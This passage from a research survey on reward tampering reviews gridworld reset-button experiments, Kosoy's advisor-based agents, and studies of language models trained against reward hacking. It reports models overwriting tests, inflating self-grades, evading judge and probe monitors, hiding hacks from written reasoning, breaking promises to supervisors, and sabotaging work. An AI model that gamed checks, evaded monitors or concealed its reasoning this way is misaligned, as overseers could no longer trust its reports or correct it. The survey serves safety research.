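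Metoyer offers an explanation but has not tested it. An almost random agent presses often enough to keep its needs low, so it collects nearly all the available satisfaction reward. When Metoyer replayed the trained policies, they earned 93–96% of the maximum. Each press is rewarded immediately, whereas an almost random agent seldom reaches the goal. Rescaling the learning signal within each batch may let the frequent small rewards outweigh the rare large one. The experiments cannot isolate this effect. Agents without rescaling also failed when they had the button, but in that setting even agents with no satisfaction reward solved none of 20 runs.

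Another possible cause is that the button removes most of the guidance that the satisfaction reward was meant to give. Under the reward formula, opening the door gives a reward of 0.25 if the need to do so is 0.5, but only 0.01 if a recent press has kept the need down to 0.1. Losing this guidance alone would leave the agents about as capable as those trained only on the task reward, which solved 11 of 20 runs with rescaling, but agents with the button solved 1 of 20 in the matching setting. For these agents, a signal they could corrupt was worse than no signal, which supports discarding such a signal when nobody can repair it.

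A large enough penalty for pressing the tampering button prevented the failure. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 agents solved DoorKey, and with a penalty of 0.1 or 1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at 0.1. Agents that faced no penalty pressed about once every 16 steps. Each need can grow to 0.1 in that time, so a typical press earned a reward of about 0.03. That is more than a penalty of 0.01 but less than one of 0.1, which may explain the sudden change. Agents with a penalty of 0.1 still learned more slowly than agents without the button, with an average success rate over the whole of training of 0.60 instead of 0.90. The penalty applied from the start of training, so the result shows how to keep an agent from getting stuck but doesn't show how to free one that already is.

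Avoiding the button would have sacrificed little reward in this case. On a smaller grid, where Metoyer could calculate the best policy exactly, access to the button added only 0.012 to the achievable total at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one. The assumption that a nearly optimal policy avoids corruption therefore holds in that grid. The chance of permanent corruption in the calculation about the new room must include the chance that the learner fails to recover, even when the door stays open.

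The evidence comes from one learning algorithm, PPO, in two simple tasks with a button the agent could always reach. Metoyer did not vary the setting that rewards PPO for acting randomly, which could matter because the failed policies were nearly random. The comparison with the best routes also assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only a 7-by-7 window.

### A reward found by search

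The failure might have been limited to hand-designed rewards. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, therefore tried 240 rewards of a similar form, built from new views, pickups, drops, and the opening and closing of doors or boxes. Metoyer used two automatic searches to find the rewards that best helped agents learn two tasks, including DoorKey. Neither search included a reset button. Before the searches began, Metoyer published the planned test and the rule for predicting its outcome.

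New agents trained with the reward that one of the searches selected solved DoorKey in 20 of 20 runs without a free reset button and in 4 of 20 with it. Their average success rate over training fell from 0.829 without the button to 0.136 with it. Agents trained on the task reward alone, with other random seeds, reached 0.286. As in the earlier experiment, the agents with the button eventually pressed it less often than chance, on 7.9% of steps, and their choices stayed much more random than those of agents without it.

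The result covers only one selected reward and one task, and the presses carried no penalty. It shows that a reward can be very useful in the environments where designers test it and still fail once tampering becomes possible. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used to select a reward.

### Habits that agents dropped

Agents without the button sometimes got stuck in a different way, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again because each pickup relieved a need. In DoorKey with rescaling, Metoyer found this habit in none of the agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step, in 9 of 20 at 1/40 and in 18 of 20 at 1/30. The habit was a bad strategy even by the observed reward, since the other two needs kept growing. Among 1,749 failed episodes by agents with this habit, the best total was −0.535, while a good solution earned at least 0.966 on every layout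 checked.

Showing the agents the goal did not help. Metoyer started some of them in the goal's room early in training and expected at most 4 of 20 to develop the habit, but 10 did, compared with 9 without this change. Turning off the rescaling removed the habit, but agents that had only the task reward could then no longer learn the task.

In KeyCorridor, the agents recovered on their own. At the fastest growth rate, with rescaling, the typical agent's key pickups peaked at about 28 per episode early in training and fell to one or two by the end, when every agent solved the task. Some of the early pickups were probably fumbling, since agents without a satisfaction reward peaked at about 6. KeyCorridor was the easier task, so the agents may have found the goal often enough to outweigh the habit, but Metoyer did not test this.

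## Who can identify corrupt states in advance

An agent that cannot count on recovering from corruption has to identify corrupt states before it enters them. Kosoy's agent gets this information from the hypotheses its designers give it and from an advisor who never enters a corrupt state. In 2019, Rohin Shah questioned both sources in a review for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, and in the discussion with Kosoy that followed.

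### Shah's objections and Kosoy's replies

Shah thought the main difficulty was finding the right hypotheses. If the shower is not corrupt under any of the robot's hypotheses, and the advisor might enter it under all of them, the robot never has a reason to delegate. It walks into the shower even though it is following the algorithm exactly.

Kosoy replied that any highly capable agent needs a rich set of hypotheses, something like the universal prior. That prior gives some probability to every computable description of the world and favours simple ones. An agent able to cause or prevent a global catastrophe must also have detailed models of people, so modelling the advisor as well should not make its task much harder. Shah suspected that far more hypotheses lead to capable behaviour than to behaviour that is both capable and safe, and doubted that real systems would have an explicit prior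 at all. Kosoy does not require an explicit prior, and uses "prior" to mean roughly whichever probabilities give an algorithm its best regret bound.

Adding hypotheses makes it more likely that the set contains the true one. But experience can correct a false hypothesis only when it makes a false prediction, and a false label for the shower makes none, because the sensor there reads 1 whether or not showering is good. The robot can learn which label is right only by watching the advisor. A larger set also weakens the guarantee, since Kosoy's regret bound grows steeply with the number of hypotheses.

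Shah next objected that the agent might find a plan that the advisor does not recognise as harmful. In Shah's example, an AI that has learned to maximise the number of paperclips builds a complicated gadget, and the advisor does not realise that the gadget is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn atoms into paperclips. Kosoy answered that the advisor would not do anything strange and complicated without understanding it. The agent may take only actions that the advisor might take, so it could not do such things either.

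That works if at least one necessary step looks strange to the advisor. But an advisor who would never enter the shower might still turn a valve, not knowing that the pipe leads to the garden, where the water will soak the robot's sensor. Such an advisor is not sane by Kosoy's definition, so the theorem remains true but does not apply to this house. Kosoy's answer therefore depends on the advisor's understanding of every step instead of on the agent's hypotheses.

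In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) offer a related defence of systems that only imitate people, explaining why they think six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction are wrong. Even if they are right, their conclusion does not automatically cover Kosoy's agent. That agent chooses the most rewarding of the actions the advisor might take, so it can combine ordinary actions into a plan the advisor would never have put together.

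Restricting the agent to what the advisor already understands would also exclude many useful plans. Kosoy therefore imagines the advisor keeping a diary and acting on complicated plans only after writing out the reasoning. The AI would have to explain its own plans in the same diary, in terms the advisor could have written and would find convincing. Shah liked this idea. Kosoy considers it an incomplete defence against manipulation, because the AI could write down only the arguments for a plan. A possible remedy is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

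Shah asked whether the method was any safer than having a person review all of the AI's actions, or whether it only required less human effort. Kosoy agreed that the existing version was more or less a less laborious form of review, with a rather conservative reviewer. The reduction in effort can be large, since the earlier example needed at most about one delegation in 130 steps. Kosoy expected more from the version that limits how far the AI departs from the advisor's policy, in which the AI would do what the advisor would do on a "best day".

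### Safety over a whole lifetime

Michael Cohen argued in *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* (2019) that even a perfect method of learning what people want might not be safe at every moment. Suppose designers have built an agent that knows exactly what counts as evidence about people's considered wishes. Since it can learn almost any values, some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, and they have a minute but positive probability of flipping exactly the bits needed to produce that sequence. The probability that the agent stays safe for its entire lifetime is therefore less than 1.

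The agent may still be asymptotically safe, meaning safe in the long run. The share of bits that cosmic rays flip settles near a very small average, which a competent learner should be able to cope with. Cohen was willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays and raised them to ask what designers should try to prove. Is any guarantee stronger than asymptotic safety achievable?

Kosoy answered that delegative reinforcement learning provides a guarantee that is more than asymptotic. An asymptotic result puts no limit on the harm an agent does before it becomes safe, whereas Kosoy's theorem limits the expected loss for each sufficiently long horizon. This does not contradict Cohen, because a disaster is still possible when the expected loss is small. Another commenter suggested aiming for a similar guarantee, that after a given time the agent's behaviour is probably close to the best possible.

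Cosmic rays cause more trouble for Kosoy's assumptions. If a stray particle can corrupt the reward signal after any action, no advisor can be sane, because a sane advisor must never take an action that could lead to a corrupt state. Kosoy had already relaxed this condition in the extension that allows a small rate of catastrophes.

Cohen's question also led to a disagreement about irreversible actions. Kosoy suggested extending the theory to more general environments by assuming that the advisor never strays so far from the best course that it cannot return. A commenter objected that this is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy replied that most reasonable-seeming actions have no very important irreversible consequences, so the assumption and the guarantee would both hold approximately. How good the approximation is depends on the task, and a theorem cannot settle it.

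### Guarantees relative to the advisor's beliefs

Kosoy's main theorems effectively require the advisor to know the true environment, which *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls unrealistic. But the agent has no safe way to discover traps by itself, so its guarantees are limited by what people know. Kosoy therefore proves a second result, in which the advisor has only beliefs about the environment and acts sensibly on them. As the horizon grows, the agent does nearly as well as anyone could expect to do with those beliefs.

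The result requires the agent to regard the advisor's beliefs as calibrated, meaning that things the advisor is 90% sure of are true 90% of the time. Suppose the robot's hallway has an open passage to the kitchen and two unmarked doors, one to the garden and one to a shower it can never leave. The advisor is 90% sure that the garden is on the left. Over a long horizon, the left door gives an average reward of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per step, compared with 0.6 for the kitchen, so the robot should go left. In one such house out of ten, it enters the shower and earns nothing from then on. The guarantee still holds, because nobody with the advisor's knowledge could have expected to do better.

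If the advisor is overconfident and right only 60% of the time, the left door is worth 0.48 and the robot should choose the kitchen. It still goes left, because the advisor's stated confidence is the same. The left door is the better choice only if the advisor is right more than 75% of the time.

Kosoy argues that, from the advisor's point of view, building such an agent is the best available strategy. The proof covers the inverse version. Extending it to the version with observed rewards would require a model in which the agent cannot see the whole state of its environment. In 2019, Kosoy described this extension as possible but not yet done.

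### Rare mistakes, slow drift and persuasion

Suppose again that the strict conditions hold, and that the advisor enters the shower by mistake once in a million steps. The robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses, a true one that the shower is corrupt and a false one that showering is truly worth 1.

If the true hypothesis describes the advisor accurately, it includes the advisor's one-in-a-million chance of entering the shower by mistake. Kosoy's algorithm lets the robot take an action alone if the advisor has any chance above zero of taking it. The robot therefore has an even chance of following the false hypothesis at the start and walking into the shower, although the advisor would probably have stayed out for 160,000 steps.

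An idealised hypothesis, under which the advisor never makes this mistake, works better here. The robot delegates, and the advisor's behaviour almost certainly reveals the right answer. If the advisor did make the mistake during one of those delegations, that would eliminate the hypothesis that the shower is corrupt, but the chance of this happening across a thousand delegations is at most about 0.1%. The designers could also let the robot take an action on its own only if the advisor has at least, say, a 5% chance of taking it. That would exclude the shower and still allow good actions that the advisor takes more than 10% of the time, but Kosoy's 2019 proof does not cover this rule.

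Slow drift is hard for the strict version to handle because it divides all states into corrupt and uncorrupt ones. Suppose an owner who scores the robot starts by valuing showers at 0, their true value, but values them 0.01 more each month. In the seventh year, the owner comes to value the shower more than the garden. The scores are slightly wrong from the first month, so a strict definition would make nearly all of the robot's life worthless. If the designers draw the line later, the robot must treat years of false scores as true.

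An advisor who can be persuaded creates another difficulty. If a misleading explanation in the diary could lead the advisor to open the shower door, a diary containing that explanation is part of a corrupt state. The agent's hypotheses would have to distinguish explanations that mislead the advisor from those that inform. Designers who could write such hypotheses would already know most of what they wanted the advisor to supply.

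### What estimation needs to know

Estimation also needs outside knowledge. All the positive results of Everitt and colleagues rely on certified safe states, a limit q on the number of corrupt states, or both. Designers can guarantee that these assumptions hold by certifying no states and setting q to the total number of states, but the assumptions then give the agent no information. If designers instead certify every state as safe, they assume there is no corruption.

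When the agent cross-checks its observations, the effect of a small mistake depends on how many faulty sensors the vote can tolerate. The robot's majority vote from three rooms fails if the kitchen's sensor is also faulty and gives the shower a reward of 1, because two wrong observations then outvote the garden's correct one. A vote from five rooms would tolerate two faulty sensors. The agent can't tolerate any faulty sensor in a certified room, because it accepts what it observes there without a vote.

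The method of Mancuso and colleagues is more sensitive to distances that are too small than to distances that are too large. In their grid of 25 cells, distances 10% too large would change nothing, because the corrupt corners would still stand out sharply from their neighbours. The algorithm would miss the corners entirely only if the distances were five times the correct values. If the distances were 10% too small, healthy neighbours whose rewards differ by 1 would conflict, and the algorithm would start marking healthy cells as corrupt.

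When designers correct rewards for a checker's error rates, small mistakes in estimating those rates do little harm if the checker is good. Suppose it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, and the designers overestimate the rate of accepted wrong answers by two percentage points. Wrong answers then receive an average corrected reward of −0.03 instead of 0. If the true rates are 40% and 50%, the same mistake lowers that average to −0.25. With this weaker checker, an overestimate of 12 points reverses the correction, so that wrong answers average 6 and correct ones 1. Rad and colleagues advise measuring early whether a checker is better than chance, because a penalty for departing from the original model cannot turn a misleading checker into a useful signal.

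Measured error rates may also soon be out of date. Gupta and Joshi report that one AI checker, working without reference answers, accepted 32% of wrong answers at first and 83% as the model producing them became stronger. Error rates also depend on the checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers, all rewritten forms of the reference answer.

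| Approach | What people must know | Who could know it | If it is slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance with a sane advisor | The advisor never enters a corrupt state or trap, and one hypothesis is true | Nobody with certainty, outside simple environments | A one-in-a-million mistake can count as permission |
| Avoidance relative to beliefs | The advisor's confidence matches how often the advisor is right | Someone with a long record of similar judgements | The agent inherits the overconfidence |
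| Cross-checking from a certified state | The signal is reliable there | Designers who control and test that state | Every judgement that relies on that state may be wrong |
| Cross-checking by majority | The largest possible number of corrupt states | Engineers with records of independent faults | Harmless with spare observations; otherwise the majority may be wrong |
| Detecting sharp jumps | How much true reward can differ between two states | Experts on the task | Slightly large distances usually do little harm; small ones condemn healthy states |
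| Correcting error rates | How often the checker makes each kind of mistake | People who regrade the current model's answers | A small bias with a good checker; a possible reversal with a poor one |
| Limiting departures | How often trusted behaviour leads to corruption | People with long records of that behaviour | Twice the rate doubles the limit on the risk |

Rare mistakes do the most damage to the method in the first row, because its algorithm treats even a very small probability as fundamentally different from zero. Most of the other methods lose accuracy more gradually, at least while they have some margin, but several still rely on people or AI systems to recognise bad results.

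### How well people and AI graders notice

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to oversee a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, failed a visible test, or passed the provided tests despite containing a silent defect. The instructions explained that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

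They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had found the defect. Such confidence ratings are a poor basis for a guarantee that depends on calibrated beliefs. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents did not help.

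Participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second half, after seeing how their first solutions had performed, compared with 10 of 36 in the first half. Their vigilance after a visible failure may have been brief. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. The defects were also planted at fixed points, whereas an agent rewarded for passing review would tend to learn which kinds of defect reviewers miss.

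AI graders can read far more than people, but their reliability depends on the task. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested six models on 517 records of coding sessions, about half of which contained reward hacking. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. F1 combines the share of hacks a grader finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If half the sessions contained a hack, tossing a coin would score about 50%.

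The models identified tampering with tests fairly well but struggled with hacks that could be recognised only by understanding the purpose of the work. They also tended to clear a session if its user had accepted the result. An AI grader can thus treat a person's failure to notice a hack as evidence that nothing is wrong, which undermines using one to check the other. The sessions were synthetic, though three engineers reviewed them for realism, and later models may do better.

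AI graders already do very well on simpler tasks. In *EvilGenie* (2025), which used contest-programming problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the unambiguous cases and missed no known hack. The paper warns that larger programs with more complex aims are probably harder. Graders can also fail on inputs that would fool no person. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which each answer was just a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these answers on average, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. They also cite a study in which training with graders that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

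People and AI graders working together can find serious misbehaviour that a model does not hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an automated auditor examined five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage the AI company Anthropic. They identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal their behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence about models that try to look safe.

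Records from outside the agent's control help identify corrupt states more than a closer reading of what the agent wrote. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied tests in which AI agents work on computers, using 456 runs that people had already judged. In one case, an agent downloaded the hidden answers and submitted results derived from them. The results were correct, so the scoring program gave the same reward as for an honest run. A detector that used only the transcript was 36% accurate at telling whether an agent had exploited a weakness, while one that used records from the surrounding test system was 96% accurate.

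BenchShield also looks for weaknesses before any agent runs, which comes closest to identifying corrupt states in advance. From the task files alone, it recovered between 77% and 100% of the known exploit chains, depending on the benchmark, while an earlier scanner recovered between 23% and 94%. BenchShield relies on the host computer and its own recording tools being trustworthy, much as Everitt and colleagues assume a certified safe state. It also cannot establish from its records that a task's scoring rule captures what the designers wanted.

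## What happens when language models are trained against tampering

When a monitor or a person catches a language model tampering during training, the developers usually subtract a penalty from the tainted answer's reward or drop the answer from the training data. These are the nearest practical equivalents to treating corruption as worthless, but they differ from the theory in ways that affect what a model learns.

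### How a penalty differs from an absorbing state

Kosoy's agent treats a corrupt state as a permanent catastrophe when it plans, before it has ever entered that state. Training with a penalty makes a language model less likely to tamper again, but only after the model has tampered and a monitor has noticed.

Suppose a camera watches the shower in the robot's house and subtracts 1 from the reading whenever it detects the robot inside. If it detects the robot half the time, the shower's reading averages 0.5, and the robot prefers the garden, which gives 0.8. Then the robot discovers that steam hides it nine times out of ten. The shower now averages 0.9, so the robot goes back. The reading minus the penalty is just another observed reward, and the steam corrupts it. In Kosoy's altered hypotheses, the shower is worth 0 whether or not the camera detects the robot.

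Discarding an answer has a weaker effect than penalising it. In GRPO, an answer marked 0 usually falls below its group's average, so the model becomes less likely to repeat it. If the answer is discarded, the model doesn't learn from the corrupt reward, but it isn't penalised for tampering either. Any tampering that the monitor misses still earns the full reward. An agent avoids an absorbing state because it is the worst state available, whereas discarding only makes detected tampering neutral.

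### Removing the model's control over its reward

Developers don't have to detect tampering that the model can't benefit from. In the November 2025 self-grading experiments described earlier, Africa and Ting trained each model for 500 rounds and used the same grading prompt whether or not the model's grade determined its reward. Any difference between the two conditions therefore came from the model's control over its reward.

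Grades were most inflated on the summarising task and much less so on tasks with clear answers. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, their grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.20 if they controlled the reward. If they didn't, their grades roughly matched their accuracy or fell below it. Africa and Ting suspect that ambiguous tasks encourage inflation because honest work might not earn a high grade, while inflating guarantees a top one.

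They also warn that a model that understands its situation might still inflate its grades after the reward is taken away, to influence whether people deploy it. Their own models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and showed no sign of this.

### Penalties on behaviour

Separating the grade from the reward does not help when a model's work can interfere with the grading, such as when the model writes code that runs alongside its tests. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this case by training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems where it could get full marks by overwriting the tests. They ran each setting ten times, with the data in a different order each time. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack the tests in all ten runs.

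The team tried two monitors. A judge, which was a much larger language model, read the finished code, and a probe, which was a small classifier, read the activity inside the network as it produced an answer. Qwen3-4B wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the penalties acted on behaviour alone. Most of the penalised runs still ended in hacking. With the loophole closed after training, the models penalised by the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those penalised by the probe solved slightly fewer.

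The reward scheme shows how little evasion this takes. Code that compiles earns 0.5 and passing the tests earns another 3, so an undetected hack earns 3.5. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average hack earns

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and sets off a false alarm 10% of the time, so it earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

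Honesty maximizes the model's expected reward only while the monitor catches at least 75% of hacks. If the model finds a style of hacking that the monitor catches 70% of the time, the expected reward for a hack is 1.4.

The models did find such styles. A block of explanation followed the code in 5% of hacks in unmonitored runs and 29% of hacks in runs with the judge. Printed test results with neat labels rose from 5% to 21%. Each of these features had a tiny correlation with the judge's mistakes, so no single feature accounts for the failure. Changing judges would not have solved the problem either. In the three runs where Wong and colleagues checked this, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three other judges that had played no part in it.

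The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first settled on hacks that the probe had been unable to recognise from the start. Once hacking dominated, the model's internal activity also shifted, so the probe gave lower scores to text it would previously have flagged. An ordinary penalty was enough to cause this, even though nothing in the training showed the model how the probe worked.

To separate accuracy from predictability, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that were given the truth but returned a wrong verdict at random. Even the monitor that was right only 70% of the time did at least as well as the real monitors, which had been at least as accurate before training. By the calculation above, a hack should have earned more than an honest attempt under this monitor, 1.4 against 0.65. The monitor did well because its mistakes followed no pattern a model could learn. This agrees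 with the studies of faulty checkers, in which errors that a model could trigger did far more damage than random ones.

Better monitors helped. A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs prevented all hacking when the team repeated those runs, and it suppressed hacking in seven new ones. But in the new runs the model's internal activity shifted about as much as it had under the original probe, so a model can learn to evade a monitor even while the monitor still suppresses hacking. Stronger judges also lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges had scored about equally beforehand.

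Models hacked less often when the penalties were larger relative to the rest of the reward, but their internal activity also shifted further from what the probe recognised. With the heaviest penalty, which was proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers that merely kept the score low. Discarding flagged answers completely prevented the internal shift, but the model still learned the hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, discarding flagged answers brought no benefit.

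Wong and colleagues then combined the lessons by lowering the threshold for flagging an answer, using easier problems, and either switching to a stronger judge or discarding the answers that a probe flagged. They tested this on two other tasks: a medical chat, where the model could get half marks by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and writing short biographies, where it could score higher by inventing details.

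| Task | Monitor | Original design | Change in hacking rate with improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4% |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2% |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9% |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2% |

The changes are relative to training without a monitor. In the medical chat, both improved designs brought hacking down to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of correct answers. The probe did badly on biographies because it recognised only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. Even without a monitor, easier programming problems reduced hacking. On the easiest set, 60% of runs ended in hacking instead of 100%, presumably because honest work earned rewards more often.

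Other researchers have had more success with penalties. *hacktrace* (2026) uses a monitor fitted to the model's own internal states and subtracts its score, multiplied by a weight, from the reward for passing the visible tests. Cheating accounted for 95.9% of Qwen3-14B's passes when it trained without a penalty, and 4.0% when it trained with a weight of 10. A pass is worth 1, so at that weight cheating has a positive average reward only if the monitor's average score for it is below 0.1, which would mean the monitor barely detects it. Weak penalties failed. A penalty based on word frequencies also failed, because the model changed its wording, but one based on a wider range of features in the code kept working for the 240 steps of the test.

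*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested whether penalizing hacks during training also reduces hacking on new tasks. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already learned to hack from examples, and deducted a fixed amount from the reward for each hack detected. Larger penalties reduced the hacking rate from 0.38 to 0.15 on one set of unfamiliar programming tasks and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another, so the model had learned more than how to satisfy one detector. However, the method needs some access to the true reward or to reliable information about which answers are hacks. Developers who have that for every answer could often reward the right behavior directly.

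### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text is valuable evidence about tampering. In 2025, OpenAI reported in *CoT Monitoring* that an ordinary language model reading this reasoning detected reward hacking much better than one given only actions and results. According to Wong and colleagues, earlier research found that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can fail to stop hacking and can obscure the reasoning instead.

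During a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

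These percentages are shares of the hacks, so they don't show how often the model hacked. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number of hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On this estimate, most of the 61% drop reflects a change in how the model wrote about hacking rather than a drop in the number of hacks it mentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change.

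The accident involved penalties on reasoning, so it cannot show what happens when developers penalise only behaviour. Wong and colleagues' results fill part of that gap, because their model wrote no reasoning. But the two kinds of penalty may not be fully separable. Wong and colleagues cite work suggesting that even a monitor that sees only the final output can lead a model to obscure its reasoning.

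A model's reasoning can also become misleading when training includes no penalty for tampering. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a March 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom varied the KL penalty, which discourages a model from departing from its original behaviour. Without this penalty, the models tended to discuss a hack before using it. With it, they more often reasoned about solving the problem properly and then hacked anyway. One possible explanation is that the penalty applies to unusual text wherever it occurs, so it discourages both writing about cheating and cheating itself, but only cheating earns a reward. Golechha and colleagues compared only a few runs and do not claim to have established the cause.

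### Learning what the grader rewards

A penalty can reduce tampering without showing why the model tampers less. The model may have learned to avoid tampering, or to do whatever it predicts the grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader penalizes tampering.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader or its company's leadership. They made two copies of the model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while the leadership wants the opposite, and the second learned the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the first copy will show the behaviour more than the second. If it follows the leadership,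 the second copy will show it more. Using two opposed copies also guards against the possibility that the articles merely brought the behaviour to mind.

They applied this to successive stages of a capability-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, they required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then gave it a task it could complete only with that tool.

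| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late model was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader valued honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look like an improvement. In 14 programming tests on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training. The preference between other authorities, such as users and the company, changed comparatively little.

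Training in reward hacking made models shift further towards the grader's preference. The average shift for the open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points to 86. Kimi K2.5, which had learned hacking less thoroughly, changed far less.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues' summary of the same research, argues that training against misbehaviour may only update a model's beliefs about what earns a reward. Such a model would avoid tampering where it expected a monitor to object, and its behaviour elsewhere would be hard to predict. The o3 results make this plausible but do not test it, because nobody penalised tampering in that experiment. Released models also go through safety training that these training stages lacked.

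Reading the model's reasoning would not have fully replaced this method. In tests of this behaviour, the o3 models wrote about the grader in 30–32% of cases but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

### Whether reward hacking spreads to other misbehaviour

A misleading reward in the robot's house affects what the robot does about the shower, whereas every reward in a language model's training changes the network it uses for all its tasks. A small hack on one task might therefore alter the model's behaviour on others.

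*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this idea, trained language models on a series of exploitable tasks that began with simple flattery and called for increasingly sophisticated gaming. Models trained on the whole series rewrote their own reward function a small share of the time, without having been trained to do so. Retraining them not to exploit the early tasks reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

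In November 2025, Anthropic published a more realistic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers told models about possible hacks, through prompts or invented documents, and then trained them on programming tasks that Anthropic actually used. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models that learned to hack also misbehaved consistently in unrelated tests. They sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their trainers' goals.

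Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, giving the model varied safety training based on human feedback, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the researchers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting, so hacking is no longer disobedience. In CRMDP terms, this moves the true reward towards the observed reward instead of correcting the observed reward.

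Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce the study with four open models. Hacking appeared consistently, but the wider misbehaviour did not. When models had learned about the hacks from documents, those that hacked misbehaved between 5.7% and 12.8% of the time on average. Most of this misbehaviour came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which one model did 65% of the time. Two of the four models had already become worse after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning, so the documents may account for part of the effect. The benefit of inoculation was also unclear, since the most misbehaviour on two of the tests in these runs occurred with inoculation prompts.

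In June 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov reported training Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b without the documents, on a wide variety of programming tasks, and letting the models discover the hacks themselves. Both models learned to hack, and they also hacked more on unfamiliar tasks, especially programming ones. However, misbehaviour stayed at about zero on the six tests from the Anthropic study, apart from one test that the untrained Kimi also sometimes failed. Yudelson and Ivanov also told one model in the strongest terms never to hack, so that each hack would disobey the instruction. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, but the model's other behaviour still didn't change.

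Their best guess is that varied training taught the models many separate tricks, whereas training on a few tricks that always work might make a model inclined to cheat in general. They concede that their training may have been too weak. The same two models did become broadly misaligned when trained on examples of insecure code.

There is firmer evidence that minor hacking spreads to serious hacking than that it spreads to unrelated misbehaviour. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models on examples of hacking that did only minor harm. Successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. After training on tasks without oversight, the rate of hacking that required the model to evade oversight rose from 23% to 50%. All the tasks had a similar structure, which makes this kind of spread easier, and the models learned from examples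 instead of discovering the hacks through rewards.

### Consequences for the three positions

None of these experiments tests Kosoy's method, because no model planned around corrupt states or asked an advisor before acting. They do show that a penalty is a poor substitute. A monitor estimates whether an answer is corrupt, and the model learns to exploit the monitor's errors as readily as errors in the original reward. MONA avoids this problem for tampering that takes several steps, because it removes the incentive to tamper without having to detect tampering.

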